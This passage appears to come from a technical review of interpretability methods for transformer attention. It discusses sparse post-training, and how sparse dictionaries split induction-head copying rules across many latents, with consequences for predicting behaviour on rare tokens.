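Changing the model can also make the graphs simpler. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes training a model further so that it leaves most possible attention connections unused, then building attribution graphs with cross-layer transcoders. In one graph, five heads accounted for 80 percent of the attribution, compared with more than forty in the original model. Across ten graphs based on GPT-2, accounting for 90 percent took about 16 times fewer pairs of tokens and 3.4 times fewer heads. However, the graphs describe the retrained model, which may have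 learned a simpler way to do the task than the original.

### One copying rule or hundreds of latents

Methods that account for attention still build in a definition of a feature. In an attention-output SAE, a multi-token transcoder or Lorsa, every latent writes a single direction. He et al. chose this design because they assume that features in the residual stream are single directions. This design suits a fixed association, such as promoting "bay" after "keep … at". It suits copying less well, because an induction head follows one rule but can write a different direction for every token it copies.

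A sparse dictionary with one direction per latent therefore divides the rule among many latents. This explains why Kissane and colleagues found hundreds of induction latents for particular tokens. Lorsa likewise has separate heads for copying "you", surnames, abbreviations and Italian words. Luger and colleagues point out that succession, in which a head turns "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "1" into "2", is divided in the same way. They add that such behaviours might be easier to understand as single units.

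To recombine latents that belong to the same copying rule, Jermyn and colleagues grouped the latents of their multi-token transcoder by their mixtures of heads, since such latents should use the same heads and differ only in what they write. The group sizes varied smoothly, as they also did for the value SAE trained on two layers. If copying and fixed associations were two distinct kinds of behaviour, there should have been a few large groups and many small ones. The researchers suggest that features lie on a continuum, from induction features that move large parts of the stream to narrow ones that move little. If so, the data do not determine how many output directions a feature should have.

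Luger and colleagues speculate that units with two to six dimensions might be enough for most attention behaviours, and that others may need nearly as many dimensions as a whole head has. There would be fewer such units, but they would be harder to describe, because a list of the texts that activate a unit does not show which of its directions it writes on each text.

The choice affects what a researcher would predict for rare cases. An induction head that copies a large part of the stream can copy a token that almost never occurs in the dictionary's training text. A dictionary that has learned to copy only common tokens may have no latent for the rare one, just as a dictionary of 99 coloured shapes has no latent for the hundredth, and would then miss the copying.
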